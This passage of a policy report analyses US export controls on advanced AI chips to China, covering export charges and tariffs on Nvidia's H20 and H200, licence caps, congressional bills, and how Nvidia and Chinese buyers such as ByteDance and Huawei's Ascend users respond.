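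The government could answer that the companies agreed to pay, and that the payment is for sales, not for handling an application. It could also argue that most of these chips travel from factories in Asia to China and never leave an American state. That second argument answers the constitutional objection well but doesn't address the statutory one. The hardest step for a challenger may be getting into court, because only someone harmed by the payment can sue, and the companies that would pay had accepted it. Nvidia nevertheless warned its investors that the arrangement could lead to litigation.

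The H20 deal raised little money. Nvidia sold about $50 million worth of the chip in the quarter that ended in October 2025, so 15 per cent would have come to about $7.5 million.

The administration wanted 25 per cent on the H200, and this time it used a tariff. President Trump imposed it under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. The BIS rule itself contains no charge, but according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), the tariff was introduced alongside it and used the same performance thresholds.

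The two measures work together because the chips must enter the United States, where customs can collect the tariff, before they go to China. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the laboratory tests have to take place in the United States. Case-by-case review is also available only for exports from the United States. Shipments from other countries still face a presumption of denial, according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

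An import duty is easier to defend in court than an export charge, because the Constitution allows duties on imports but not on exports. A challenger would have to argue that this duty is really an export tax, since the chips enter the country only to be re-exported. Importers can often reclaim duty on goods they re-export, so the duty raises money from this trade only if the government withholds that refund.

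A charge is a weak security measure. It leaves the chip's performance unchanged and gives the government a financial interest in approving sales. It could still help by making computing power more expensive, but only if the seller passes it on to buyers. Nvidia keeps roughly three-quarters of its revenue as gross profit, so it could absorb a 15 or 25 per cent charge without raising the price for Chinese buyers.

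### A cap on quantity

The January 2026 rule sets its cap at half of total American sales of the same chip, counted from when the chip first went on sale in the United States to the date of the application.

The cap limits China's total computing power more directly than the other conditions do, but the allowance rises whenever American customers buy more, regardless of how many chips Huawei produces or smugglers bring in. It stops growing when American customers move to a newer model. Each eligible chip model also has its own allowance, so AMD's MI325X adds to the total that the H200 cap permits. A fixed annual limit on combined computing power would avoid these problems, but officials would have to choose and defend the number.

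A cap takes effect on publication but changes nothing until sales approach it. The cap had been in force for seven months by the time of the August 2026 deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent. Those deliveries were a small fraction of any plausible allowance, and there is no sign that the cap had limited any sales by then.

BIS can change the cap's ratio as easily as it set it. A lawsuit over the cap would face the same obstacles as one over the other conditions. Checking compliance is harder because Nvidia does not publish its American shipments by model, so BIS has to rely on the seller's own figures or audit them.

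### Is-informed letters

Under its regulations, BIS can tell a company by "specific notice" that an item needs a licence, even if the item is below every published threshold. BIS can do this when there is an unacceptable risk that someone will use the item for a listed purpose, such as a supercomputer in China. An official can give the notice orally and follow it with a letter within two working days.

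Nvidia received such a notice about the H20 on 9 April 2025. The same day, NPR reported that the White House had backed away from restricting the chip after Huang attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, President Trump's club in Florida. On 14 April officials told Nvidia that the requirement would last indefinitely, and Nvidia told investors the next day. According to Nvidia's filing, the government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The requirement also covered any other Nvidia chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two, so Nvidia could not avoid it by renaming the product.

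The surprise was expensive for Nvidia, which wrote off $4.5 billion in unsold chips and purchase commitments and said it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion worth of H20s before the quarter ended on 27 April. Press reports put the chip's price at $12,000 to $15,000, so the undelivered orders come to about 170,000 to 210,000 chips. This number roughly measures what the government gained by acting without notice, since Nvidia could have delivered many of those chips during a 30-day warning period.

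The letter was also easy to reverse. In July Nvidia said that officials had promised to grant licences for the H20, and BIS began issuing them in August. BIS could leave the licence requirement in place because approving applications was enough to reopen the market.

A letter binds only the company that receives it. AMD learned separately that its MI308 needed a licence and warned of up to $800 million in charges. Competitors, customers and the public may never see the text. In April 2025, Intel reportedly described the memory and interconnect limits to Chinese clients. Two Senate bills later contained identical figures, so the press reports were probably accurate.

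A company could argue that BIS had used a power over specific risks to ban a whole product line for a country. That argument has some force when the stated risk is a supercomputer and most of the chips go to internet companies. But a chipmaker depends on BIS for future licences, so it has a strong reason not to sue. Letters to individual companies suit an emergency in which a few known sellers account for nearly all the trade. They are a poor basis for lasting policy because companies that have not received one cannot tell where the limit is.

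### Published rules

A published rule applies to every seller and gives chip designers an explicit limit. BIS usually issues chip controls as interim final rules, which take effect before the public can comment. For example, the November 2026 rule on remote access took effect on publication, with 60 days for comments afterwards. Drafting the text and negotiating it with other departments before publication is the slow part.

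BIS released the October 2023 rule that covered the A800 and H800 on 17 October and set it to take effect on 17 November. On 23 October the government told Nvidia by letter that the requirement applied immediately to its most powerful data-centre chips. Combining a letter with a rule is a good approach because the letter kept Nvidia from rushing out its remaining stock before the rule took effect, and the rule gave everyone else a common standard.

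Publishing a rule does little to bind a later administration, as the AI Diffusion Rule shows. The Biden administration issued it in January 2025 to limit chip exports to most of the world. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, but formally removed it only in November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). BIS says there that it never enforced the rule. For the year and a half between the announcement and the removal, a company reading the regulations would have found requirements that the government had abandoned.

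### Bans in statute

Only Congress can stop a president from reopening a market. Sponsors of legislation to do so prefer to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill. Wilson (2025) noted in *FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* that Congress had passed an NDAA for 65 years in a row when the 2026 version became law, so an amendment that survives the negotiations has a good chance of enactment. The NDAA can also include measures on other subjects. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) contains a water resources act and a forestry act.

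Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, took this approach in September 2025 with an amendment, the *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (Congressional Record, 2025). It would have given American buyers a right of first refusal. Before selling an advanced chip to China, a company would have had to publish the price and quantity, wait at least 15 business days, and give preference to any American who wanted to buy on the same terms. The company would also have had to certify that it had no backlog of American orders, expected the sale to create none, and was not offering foreigners better terms. BIS would have had to refuse any application without these certifications.

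The Senate passed the measure as part of its defence bill, but Congress left it out of the final act, which President Trump signed on 18 December 2025. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) attributes this to lobbying by Nvidia with White House support. Nvidia said at the time that it never deprived American customers to serve others, and that the bill would restrict competition worldwide to solve a problem that did not exist.

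Some of the bill still made it into the January 2026 rule for the H200. According to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), the rule incorporated the bill's core principles. Its certifications about American orders and factory capacity resemble the bill's, but it has no public notice or waiting period, so an American buyer who wants the chips has no way to learn of a sale and claim them.

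Banks introduced another bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), on 30 April 2026 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. As introduced, it would require BIS to deny every licence to export "restricted" chips to China and other countries of concern. BIS could approve a licence for the wider group of "covered" chips only after giving two congressional committees at least 30 days' notice, a copy of the application, and certifications about military use, American supply and the American lead in computing power.

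A chip would be restricted if its TPP was at least 21,000, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its performance density at least 21. The H200, with a density of 19.4, would fall just outside these limits. For chips first marketed after 1 January 2026, the TPP limit would drop to 4,800, with still lower limits for dense chips. Nvidia could therefore seek licences for the H200 but not for a new chip with half its speed. This would remove most of the incentive to design downgraded versions. A new chip with the H20's specifications would not be banned, because its TPP and density are just low enough, but its fast memory would still make it a covered chip.

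The April version would also have cancelled existing licences for covered chips and stopped new ones until two weeks after the administration sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. It set no deadline for the strategy, so the administration would have controlled how long the freeze lasted. Banks's July summary of the version in the Senate's defence bill mentions neither provision and describes the ban on the most advanced chips as an 18-month extension of President Trump's own policy.

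Congress's power over individual licences depends on the details of the bill. The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) supported a House version modelled on the process for arms sales, under which Congress could block a licence within 30 days by enacting a joint resolution of disapproval. Such a resolution needs the President's signature, or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override a veto. In 2019 Congress passed three such resolutions against arms sales, President Trump vetoed all three, and the Senate failed to override him. The notice period would still delay each licence and let the committees see its terms, and these effects may matter more than the power to block it.

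The House passed its version of the defence bill by 216 votes to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In early December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to let the chip measures into the final text, just before a hearing at which senators questioned Huang about the diversion of Nvidia chips to China. A senior House Republican released the final text on 8 December. The text also includes the Chip Security Act, on tracking chips, and the MATCH Act, on chipmaking equipment.

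As of 9 December 2026 the bill was not yet law. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the House could vote on it within the week. The article quoted Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, as saying the bill would ban exports of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. The Business Times put the period at 18 months or more and expected Congress to pass the controls within days.

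Supporters make two main arguments. Senator Jeanne Shaheen, one of the sponsors, said that America is sure to lose its technological lead if it ships advanced chips to its main competitor (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). FDD Action adds that American companies should not have to wait behind Chinese customers for chips.

The industry's supporters want Congress to leave chips out of the defence bill. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026), a column by a former Republican congressman, argues that this would protect American technology without harming the chip industry. Huang has long argued for looser controls, saying that controls hand the Chinese market to Huawei and deprive American companies of revenue that pays for research. In December 2025 he said the GAIN AI Act would do the United States more harm than the AI Diffusion Rule. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to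 global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that the Chinese embassy also objected to the new bills, warning of damage to global supply chains.

The revenue argument is weaker against this ban than against a ban on the H200. BIS's default is already to refuse licences for Blackwell chips, so Nvidia would lose few sales it could make today. It would, however, lose the chance to persuade the President to change the policy, as it persuaded him to do for the H20 and the H200.

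A better objection is that the law would be too rigid. Under the April text, BIS could not revise the limits for restricted chips until two years after the strategy reached Congress. The House version sets a similar wait of 18 months for covered chips. If a designer found a gap, BIS could still add the chip to its own control list and refuse licences, so the delay would mainly prevent officials from relaxing a limit that had become pointless. An expiry date would solve much of that problem. If the President signs the bill in December 2026 and the 18 months start then, the ban will run until June 2028, when the first Blackwell chips will be more than three years old.

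## Predicting what the seller will do

When a government restricts a chip, its maker can redesign it, write off the inventory, use the factory capacity for other customers, demand payment in advance, lobby for a reversal or leave the market. Nvidia has tried most of these since 2022, often several at once, and has reported figures for many of them in its accounts.

### Why companies sell weakened products

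Manufacturers were weakening their own products long before these export controls. *Damaged Goods* (Deneckere and McAfee, 1996) argued that a manufacturer may damage part of its output on purpose so that it can charge different customers different prices. Intel, for example, made its 486SX processor of 1991 by switching off the floating-point unit in a more expensive chip. *Pricing Damaged Goods* (McAfee, 2007) describes how Sharp made a lesser DVD player by hiding one of the player's controls, which let it sell two products while keeping the economies of scale of making one.

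Making the weakened version saves the company little or nothing in production, so the gain has to come from pricing. Suppose either version costs $5 to make. Ten demanding customers would pay $100 for the full version or $50 for the weakened one, and ten casual customers would pay $40 or $35. A company that sells only the full version does best by charging $100 and selling only to the demanding customers, for a profit of $950. If it adds the weakened version at $35, demanding customers could buy that and come out $15 ahead, so it has to cut the full version to $85 to keep them from switching. Its profit still rises to $1,100. Selling a weakened version can therefore leave nobody worse off, because the demanding customers pay less than before and the casual ones can now buy something.

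Under an export rule, a Chinese company cannot legally buy the full version at any price, so Nvidia doesn't need to make the weaker one unattractive to its best customers, as an ordinary seller would. The theory therefore predicts that Nvidia will degrade its chips only as much as the rule requires, leaving them just under the limit, like the H20, which was 1.3 per cent below it. The finding that everyone can gain doesn't carry over, because the model includes only the seller and the buyers, and governments restrict chips to prevent harm to others.

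### Redesigning the chip

Designing a new AI chip takes years, but a chipmaker can make a downgraded one from a finished design. Chipmakers build a large die from many identical blocks, and they routinely disconnect some of them permanently during testing because few large dies are free of faults. The H100's die, for example, has 144 main processing blocks, of which Nvidia enables 132. To make a weaker version, the company disconnects more blocks or some of the links, and may also fit different memory. The factory can keep making the same die, and customers can keep running the same software.

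Sellers can produce a replacement design very quickly. In August 2022 the US government told Nvidia that the A100 and H100 would need licences for China, and Nvidia confirmed in early November that the A800 existed. In 2023 SemiAnalysis published the specifications of the H20 and two smaller related chips within a month of the new rule. Deliveries took longer because server makers had to build and test systems around the chip. If a rule leaves one important measurement unrestricted, officials can expect a replacement design within about three months and large deliveries a few months after that.

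Redesigning chips for China has become much less attractive since 2025, because the H20 letter also covered close equivalents and the January 2026 cap allows no sales of a China-only chip. Nvidia (2026) told investors in August that it could not make a competitive data-centre product for wide distribution in China that both the US and Chinese governments would approve. The company also reported that selling downgraded chips carries a legal risk. In September 2025 Chinese antitrust regulators made a preliminary finding that Nvidia had discriminated against Chinese customers by offering them degraded products. They said this broke the conditions on which China had approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, a networking company.

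### Writing off stock

A company that no longer expects to sell its inventory has to write down the inventory's value. It also has to record a loss on components it has promised to buy but can't use. Nvidia's $4.5 billion charge on the H20 in the quarter to April 2025 included both kinds of loss (Nvidia, 2025). Nvidia also had orders it could not ship that quarter, and it expected to lose $8 billion of H20 revenue in the next one, according to Alpha Spread's *Q1-2026 Earnings Call* (2025).

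AMD had warned of up to $800 million in charges on its MI308 and recorded about that much in the quarter to June 2025. For both companies, the charge was about a tenth of that quarter's revenue.

A seller can still sell chips it has written off. In the quarter to July 2025 Nvidia sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China, where no licence was needed. Nvidia (2025) said this released $180 million that it had set aside against H20 stock. At the press estimates of $12,000 to $15,000 each, the sale covered roughly 43,000 to 54,000 chips. Those chips don't count towards the computing power that the restriction removed from the market, although it did keep them out of Chinese data centres.

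The same sale gives a rough idea of how profitable the H20 was. If Nvidia had written these chips off completely, they cost about 28 cents to make per dollar of sales, a gross margin of 72 per cent. At that margin, sales of $4.6 billion a quarter would have earned back the $4.5 billion charge in about four months. Though large, such a loss would not stop a company from designing another chip for the same market if it expected a year or more of sales.

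Nvidia took a much smaller charge on the H200 than on the H20, at $0.4 billion in the first half of its 2027 financial year (to July 2026). It had received licences from February, but Beijing restricted purchases and demand fell. The charge was probably smaller because of caution as well as luck, since Nvidia had good reason after the H20 to hold less stock for China.

### Nvidia's sales in China, quarter by quarter

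Nvidia had sold only about $60 million of H20s under licence by the time of its annual report for the year to January 2026. The H200 sold better. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales in the quarter to October 2026, about 2 per cent of Nvidia's announced revenue of $115.8 billion.

| Quarter ending | Data-centre chip sales to China | Total revenue |
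| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | $4.6 billion (H20) | $44.1 billion |
| July 2025 | No H20 sales | $46.7 billion |
| October 2025 | About $50 million (H20) | $57.0 billion |
| January 2026 | About $10 million (H20) | $68.1 billion |
| April 2026 | No H200 sales reported | $81.6 billion |
| July 2026 | Less than $0.9 billion (H200) | $96.2 billion |
| October 2026 | $2.4 billion (Hopper) | $115.8 billion |
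| January 2027 (outlook) | None assumed | $130.0 billion |

Licensed sales over the five quarters to October 2026 came to $3.4 billion at most, less than Nvidia had sold in the single quarter when the government stopped the H20. If an H200 sells for $25,000 to $35,000, the $2.4 billion would be about 70,000 to 95,000 chips, several times the roughly 20,000 that ByteDance and Tencent received in August. The number of chips may be lower, because "Hopper data center products" can include circuit boards and other equipment.

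Nvidia's revenue by region can't replace these figures. The company assigns revenue to the country where its direct customer is headquartered, and the chips may go to a different company in a different country.

On 17 November, Nvidia forecast sales of $130.0 billion for the next quarter, excluding China (Wraight, 2026, *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn*). Colette Kress gave the forecast as interim chief executive, after Jensen Huang had resigned. On the same call, the chairman, Harvey Jones, insisted that the board did not intend to bring Huang back (Wheatley, 2026, *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*). The board reinstated Huang six days later, according to NPR.

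There is no sign that Huang's return has changed Nvidia's assumption about China, and little reason to expect it to. Nvidia was already leaving data-centre revenue from China out of its outlook in February 2026, when Huang was in charge. It usually updates its outlook with its results, so the next update would be in early 2027.

An outlook that assumes no sales is also weak evidence that there will be none. Nvidia assumed no data-centre computing revenue from China for the quarter to October, but sold $2.4 billion. A company doesn't hurt its standing with investors by leaving out revenue that two governments could block. Kress's statement that Nvidia was no longer shipping the chips is much better evidence, because it describes what the company was doing.

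### Moving capacity to other customers

A chipmaker that loses one market can use the same factory capacity to make something else, if other customers want it. TSMC makes both Hopper chips, such as the H200, and Blackwell chips on its 4-nanometre process. It then packages them by mounting the processor and its high-bandwidth memory on a base that connects them. IFP pointed out that the two generations compete for much of the same processor production, memory and packaging capacity. If any of these is fully booked, building more H200s for China means building fewer Blackwell chips for other customers.

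The signs in 2026 all pointed to scarcity. Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies and capacity rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in the three months to July, and the company said it faced supply constraints. *Nvidia data centre revenue more than doubled to $89B* (Global News, 2026) reported that the company also forecast memory shortages. This forecast matters most here because all of these chips need memory. Huang said that growth "would be a lot higher" without the constraints, according to *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026).

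Even when chips are scarce, a sale to China does not always take one from another customer. Nvidia wrote off H200 stock in the same months that it was short of supplies. A finished H200 cannot become a Blackwell chip, so selling it to China displaces nothing unless another customer would have bought it. The sale also displaces nothing if customers elsewhere run out of electricity or buildings before they run out of chips, and Nvidia warned that shortages of land, power and finance could hold back its customers. But when the factories are full, an H200 that TSMC has yet to start making will usually displace other production, unless suppliers can expand in time.

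Newer chips complicate this. Nvidia began shipping its next generation, Rubin, in the second half of 2026. TSMC makes Rubin's processors on a more advanced process, so they do not compete with Hopper for production lines. The two still compete for packaging capacity, and memory makers have to divide their own capacity between the types of memory the two chips use.

Whether Nvidia would rather make H200s or Blackwell chips such as the B300 depends on how much revenue each brings in per unit of scarce parts. IFP's estimates imply that a B300 sells for about 1.65 times as much as an H200. The B300 uses two large processor dies and 288 GB of memory, while the H200 uses one die and 141 GB. On those numbers, an H200 brings in about 21 per cent more revenue per die than a B300 and about 24 per cent more per gigabyte of memory.

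The 25 per cent tariff reverses this. Nvidia said it could not pass any of the tariff on to customers. If customs officials value the chip at its selling price, the H200 brings in about 9 per cent less than the B300 per die and 7 per cent less per gigabyte. These differences are small and rest on estimated prices from late 2025. They also leave out the networking equipment that Nvidia sells with Blackwell systems, and including it would favour Blackwell further. The estimates suggest that Nvidia gives up little by leaving China while its chips are sold out, at least in the short run, and that a modest charge can change its preference.

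### Demanding prepayment

A seller can also shift political risk to the customer by asking for full payment before it builds or ships the chips. If either government then blocks the sale, the buyer has to recover the money. In January 2026, Reuters reported that Nvidia was demanding full payment in advance from Chinese customers for the H200. Nvidia denied this and said it would never ask customers to pay for products they did not receive.

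Nvidia's accounts fit the denial better than the report. If Nvidia had held non-refundable payments for its H200s, it would have had little reason to write off $0.4 billion of the chips. Prepayment may have covered some orders, but it can't have covered all of the stock and purchase commitments. Demanding cash in advance would also have been unusual, because Nvidia was giving some of its most creditworthy customers elsewhere longer to pay. This helped raise the amount that customers owed it from $38 billion to $63 billion in the six months to July 2026.

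Buyers will agree to prepay only if they badly want the chip and have no good alternative. If Chinese companies refuse, that is useful evidence that their demand is weak, though it may also mean they expect their own government to stop the purchase.

### Lobbying, or leaving the market

Lobbying is cheap compared with the sales at stake. Huang put the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year, according to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's earnings call in November 2025. At Nvidia's usual gross margin of about 75 per cent, that would yield more than $37 billion in gross profit. The real gain would be smaller while supplies are short, because some of the chips sold to China would otherwise have gone to other customers. But even a small chance of winning a fraction of that market would justify heavy spending on lobbying, so officials should expect it whenever a restriction is up for review.

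Nvidia opposed bills in Congress and lobbied before it received permission to sell the H20 and then the H200. Permission did not bring back the lost sales, largely because of the Chinese government. A seller can therefore get U.S. approval and still end up with unsold stock.

Nvidia's argument for staying in China goes beyond current revenue. It told investors that its exclusion had helped competitors attract more customers and developers, who would then help them challenge it worldwide. This is plausible because software written for one company's chips takes work to move to another's. But Nvidia has an interest in making the claim, and the revenue figures don't yet show any damage. Total revenue roughly doubled in the year to October 2026, even though licensed data-centre chips for China contributed almost nothing until the last two quarters.

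By August 2026 Nvidia described itself as "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-centre computing market. It still shipped gaming and workstation chips there, and said it wanted to return with a data-centre system that both governments would approve. This kind of exit is easy to reverse because the company keeps its contacts and software in the country and can resume sales as soon as the politics allow, as it did in mid-2026.

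### What happened to other American suppliers

Nvidia is unusual because it has more demand than it can meet. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, examines what happened to a much wider group of American suppliers after BIS placed their Chinese customers on the Entity List or one of two similar lists. The study matches hand-collected names and listing dates to a database of which companies sell to which.

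They measured the immediate damage from share prices, using 250 events involving 156 American suppliers between 2010 and 2022. For each event, they compared the supplier's share price with the prediction of a standard stock market model, from ten days before the announcement to twenty days after it. Affected suppliers lost about 2.5 per cent, which was $857 million for the average supplier and about $130 billion in total.

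Crosignani and colleagues measured the slower effects by following suppliers for three years before and after a customer's listing. They compared those suppliers with similar-sized companies in the same industry that also exported to China but had no listed customers. Revenue, profitability and employment fell at the affected suppliers relative to the comparison companies, and banks tightened their lending to them. The suppliers' capital spending did not fall significantly.

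The suppliers also pulled back further than the law required. The rate at which they dropped Chinese customers not on any list rose by 50 to 75 per cent, and they formed 60 to 68 per cent fewer new relationships in China. The authors suggest that the suppliers feared future controls, or feared that customers not on a list would resell to companies that were. In the three years after a listing, the suppliers did not replace the lost business with new customers in the United States or in friendly countries.

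Crosignani and colleagues have solid evidence that controls can hurt the companies that have to obey them. Their comparison group is well chosen, and they found no sign that the two groups' relationships with Chinese customers were already diverging beforehand. In the three-year analysis, where BIS had listed the same Chinese customer several times, they counted the supplier only if the first listing had also hit its share price hardest. This removed 17 of the 156 cases. They report similar but noisier results with those cases included, so the choice may have made the effects look a little clearer than they are.

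The findings apply only partly to downgraded chips. The study covers bans on sales to particular customers, while a chip threshold restricts a product for a whole country and leaves the seller free to offer a weaker one. The larger difference is that the average supplier in the study couldn't find new buyers, whereas Nvidia had buyers waiting. The $130 billion figure is therefore a poor basis for estimating what a chip rule costs Nvidia in 2026. The study is a better guide to a smaller chipmaker, or to Nvidia if the boom in AI spending ends while the Chinese market is still closed.

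### Early signs of the seller's choice

Most of a seller's choices leave a public trace within one quarter, and several appear sooner.

| Seller's choice | Early sign | What can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Redesign | Specifications of a new model just inside the limit, often in the trade press within weeks | The maker may announce a chip and never ship it in volume |
| Write-off | A notice to investors within days, then a charge in the quarterly accounts | The company may sell the same chips later |
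| Moving capacity | Sales of the restricted chip outside China; rising supply commitments without a rise in unsold stock | Commitments also rise because of general growth |
| Prepayment | Growing customer deposits; reports from buyers | Accounts rarely separate Chinese customers from others |
| Lobbying | Quarterly disclosures that name bills; meetings with senior officials | Companies lobby while pursuing every other option |
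| Leaving | A statement that shipments have stopped | An outlook that assumes no sales may only be caution |

The quarterly accounts are slower than the trade press but more reliable, because a company faces legal penalties for misstating them.

Nvidia's next accounts will provide the most useful evidence about its halt in November 2026. A new charge on the H200 would suggest that the company was still holding stock for China and no longer expected to sell it soon. If it takes no charge and reports further sales of Hopper chips outside China, it has probably found other buyers.

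## Predicting what the buyers will do

A Chinese company that may lose access to a permitted chip can buy more of it early, switch to Chinese chips, make do with fewer chips, or wait. The large internet companies often do several of these at once.

### Buying early

A chip keeps working after its sale becomes illegal, so a company that expects a ban has a reason to order ahead. Ordering ahead ties up money, and the chip loses value as better ones come out. But if the ban arrives first, the company has to pay extra to do the same work some other way. Buying early pays if

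p × s > h

where p is the probability of a ban, s is the extra cost of the substitute, and h is the cost of buying early, with s and h as shares of the chip's price. Suppose that buying six months ahead costs 15 per cent of the price and that the substitute would cost 50 per cent more. The buyer should then order early once it thinks a ban is more than 30 per cent likely. These numbers are only illustrative. In early 2025 the cost of buying early was probably close to zero, because companies were short of computing power and could use every chip on arrival.

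Before the October 2023 rule, Alibaba, ByteDance and Baidu had ordered more than $5 billion of chips for 2024, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2023). Nvidia was trying to deliver some of them before the rule was due to take effect in mid-November, but the government then made it effective immediately. Much of the $5 billion was presumably ordinary demand for the following year, so the figure is an upper limit on their stockpiling.

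The rush before April 2025 was larger. Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion worth of H20s in the first three months of the year, according to techpartner.news' *Chinese firms order US$16 billion worth of new Nvidia chips* (2025), which cited The Information. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent alone had asked for about a million chips, roughly a year's supply, to be delivered by the end of May if possible, according to a Nikkei Asia article on the business site KrASIA. Nvidia delivered several billion dollars' worth before the licence requirement stopped it. An executive at a Chinese technology company said everyone had seen the restriction coming.

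Nvidia's disclosures make the $16 billion plausible. Its H20 sales in the quarter to April, the orders it could not ship and the sales it expected to lose in the next quarter add up to $15.1 billion.

### How stockpiling distorts the figures

Suppose buyers need 250,000 chips a quarter and order an extra 250,000 just before a ban. Sales double to 500,000, then fall to zero. Buyers have enough chips for the first three months of the ban because they are using their stock, and after that they are short 250,000 a quarter. An analyst who compares sales in the two quarters will conclude that the ban cut supply by 500,000 chips a quarter, twice the true figure.

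The H20 followed this pattern. Fortune (2025) reported analysts' estimates that Nvidia shipped about a million H20s in 2024 for around $12 billion, an average of $3 billion a quarter. Sales then rose to $4.6 billion in the quarter to April 2025, even though deliveries stopped more than two weeks before it ended. In the next quarter Nvidia sold none in China. Multiplying the April quarter's sales by four gives an annual loss of $18.4 billion, about 50% more than the 2024 sales.

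The 2024 figure is the better baseline, but it is probably too low because demand grew in early 2025, after DeepSeek released its low-cost models. Tencent began building them into WeChat that February, and smaller healthcare and education companies started buying servers to run them. Orders are a worse guide to demand than sales, because buyers who expect a shortage often order more than they need, hoping to get a larger share.

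Weak sales after a restriction are just as hard to interpret. When Washington allowed H20 sales again in the summer of 2025, buyers still had chips from the rush, and their own government was discouraging purchases, so low sales did not show that buyers no longer wanted the chip.

### Chinese chips compared with the H20 and H200

Huawei's Ascend series is the main Chinese alternative. The two versions of its 950 chip, the successor to the 910C, have the same processor but different memory.

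| Chip | TPP | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 96 GB | 4,000 GB/s | $12,000–15,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 141 GB | 4,800 GB/s | $25,000–35,000 |
| Ascend 910C | about 12,000 | 128 GB | 3,200 GB/s | about 12% below the H200 |
| Ascend 950PR | about 8,000 | 128 GB | 1,600 GB/s | – |
| Ascend 950DT | about 8,000 | 96 or 144 GB | 4,000 GB/s | about $20,000 (assumed) |

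The 910C's price follows from IFP's estimate that the H200 offers 16 per cent more processing power per dollar. Epoch AI assumed the 950DT's price. Huawei recently raised the chip's price by 60 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). If the assumed price predates the increase, the 950DT now costs about $32,000, as much as an H200.

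All three Ascend chips have several times the arithmetic performance of the H20, so they are better suited to training. In inference, however, the 950PR's slower memory limits it to at most 23 tokens a second for a single user of a 70 GB model, compared with 57 on an H20. Huawei designed the 950PR for the first stage of inference, when the chip processes the user's whole prompt at once and arithmetic matters most. Tom's Hardware reported an estimate that the 950PR outperforms the H20 by 2.8 times, but nobody can check this directly because the H20 does not support 4-bit arithmetic.

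The 950DT matches the H20's memory bandwidth but costs more. The H20 provided roughly 270 to 330 megabytes a second of bandwidth per dollar, compared with 200 for the 950DT at its assumed price and between about 140 and 190 for the H200. The H20's advantage helps explain why Chinese companies wanted so many of the chips despite their slow arithmetic.

Chinese chips also deliver less of their rated performance. The 910C has 76 per cent of the H100's processing power on paper, but the think tank CFR reports that DeepSeek researchers found it delivered 60 per cent of the H100's performance. IFP attributes such gaps to software that often malfunctions and is hard to fix, especially in large clusters.

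Even so, large Ascend clusters do work. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia that runs 910B and 910C chips with the combined processing power of about 81,000 H100s.

Other Chinese suppliers include Cambricon, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, Baidu's Kunlunxin and Hygon. Their chips use different software, communication systems and number formats, so a buyer can't easily combine them in one training cluster. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) found little public evidence that anyone had trained a single model on chips from several vendors. A company can still give each type of chip separate work, such as experiments or inference.

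### The cost of leaving CUDA

Developers control Nvidia's chips through CUDA, the company's software platform. Most write their models in a framework such as PyTorch, which calls short programs called kernels for operations like matrix multiplication. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2018 and is much less mature.

To move a model to Ascend, engineers replace any kernels written specifically for Nvidia chips, check that the results still match, and tune the new version for speed. If the company keeps some Nvidia chips, its engineers then have to maintain both versions. Most of this cost does not depend on the number of chips. If a move costs $20 million in engineers' time, it adds $200 per chip for a company with 100,000 chips and $20,000 per chip for a company with 1,000.

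Switching to different chips is also easier for inference than for training. A developer can adapt a finished model once and run many independent copies, so a fault in one group of chips interrupts only that group. In training, one slow or broken machine can hold up thousands of others. Researchers also keep changing the design of the model they are training, so they regularly need new kernels.

Cunningham estimated that a GB300, one of Nvidia's leading Blackwell chips, does about three times as much inference as Huawei's 950DT but eight to ten times as much training. A company with both types of chip should therefore use its Nvidia chips for training. The Straits Times reported that leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, largely do this.

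DeepSeek reportedly tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. According to Epoch AI, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips.

Liao Heng, chief scientist at Huawei's chip subsidiary HiSilicon, says the software gap has narrowed sharply. He says it was Ascend's biggest obstacle two years ago, but new programming languages have since made leading developers less dependent on CUDA (Phoenix/凤凰网, *华为：昇腾AI芯片中国份额已超过英伟达*, 2026). Liao has an obvious interest in saying so. Epoch AI still puts Huawei's CANN software years behind CUDA, though it expects CANN to improve as more Chinese developers use it and report faults.

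### How many chips China can make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 output would have the processing power of about 880,000 H200s, less than 4 per cent of what Nvidia is likely to ship.

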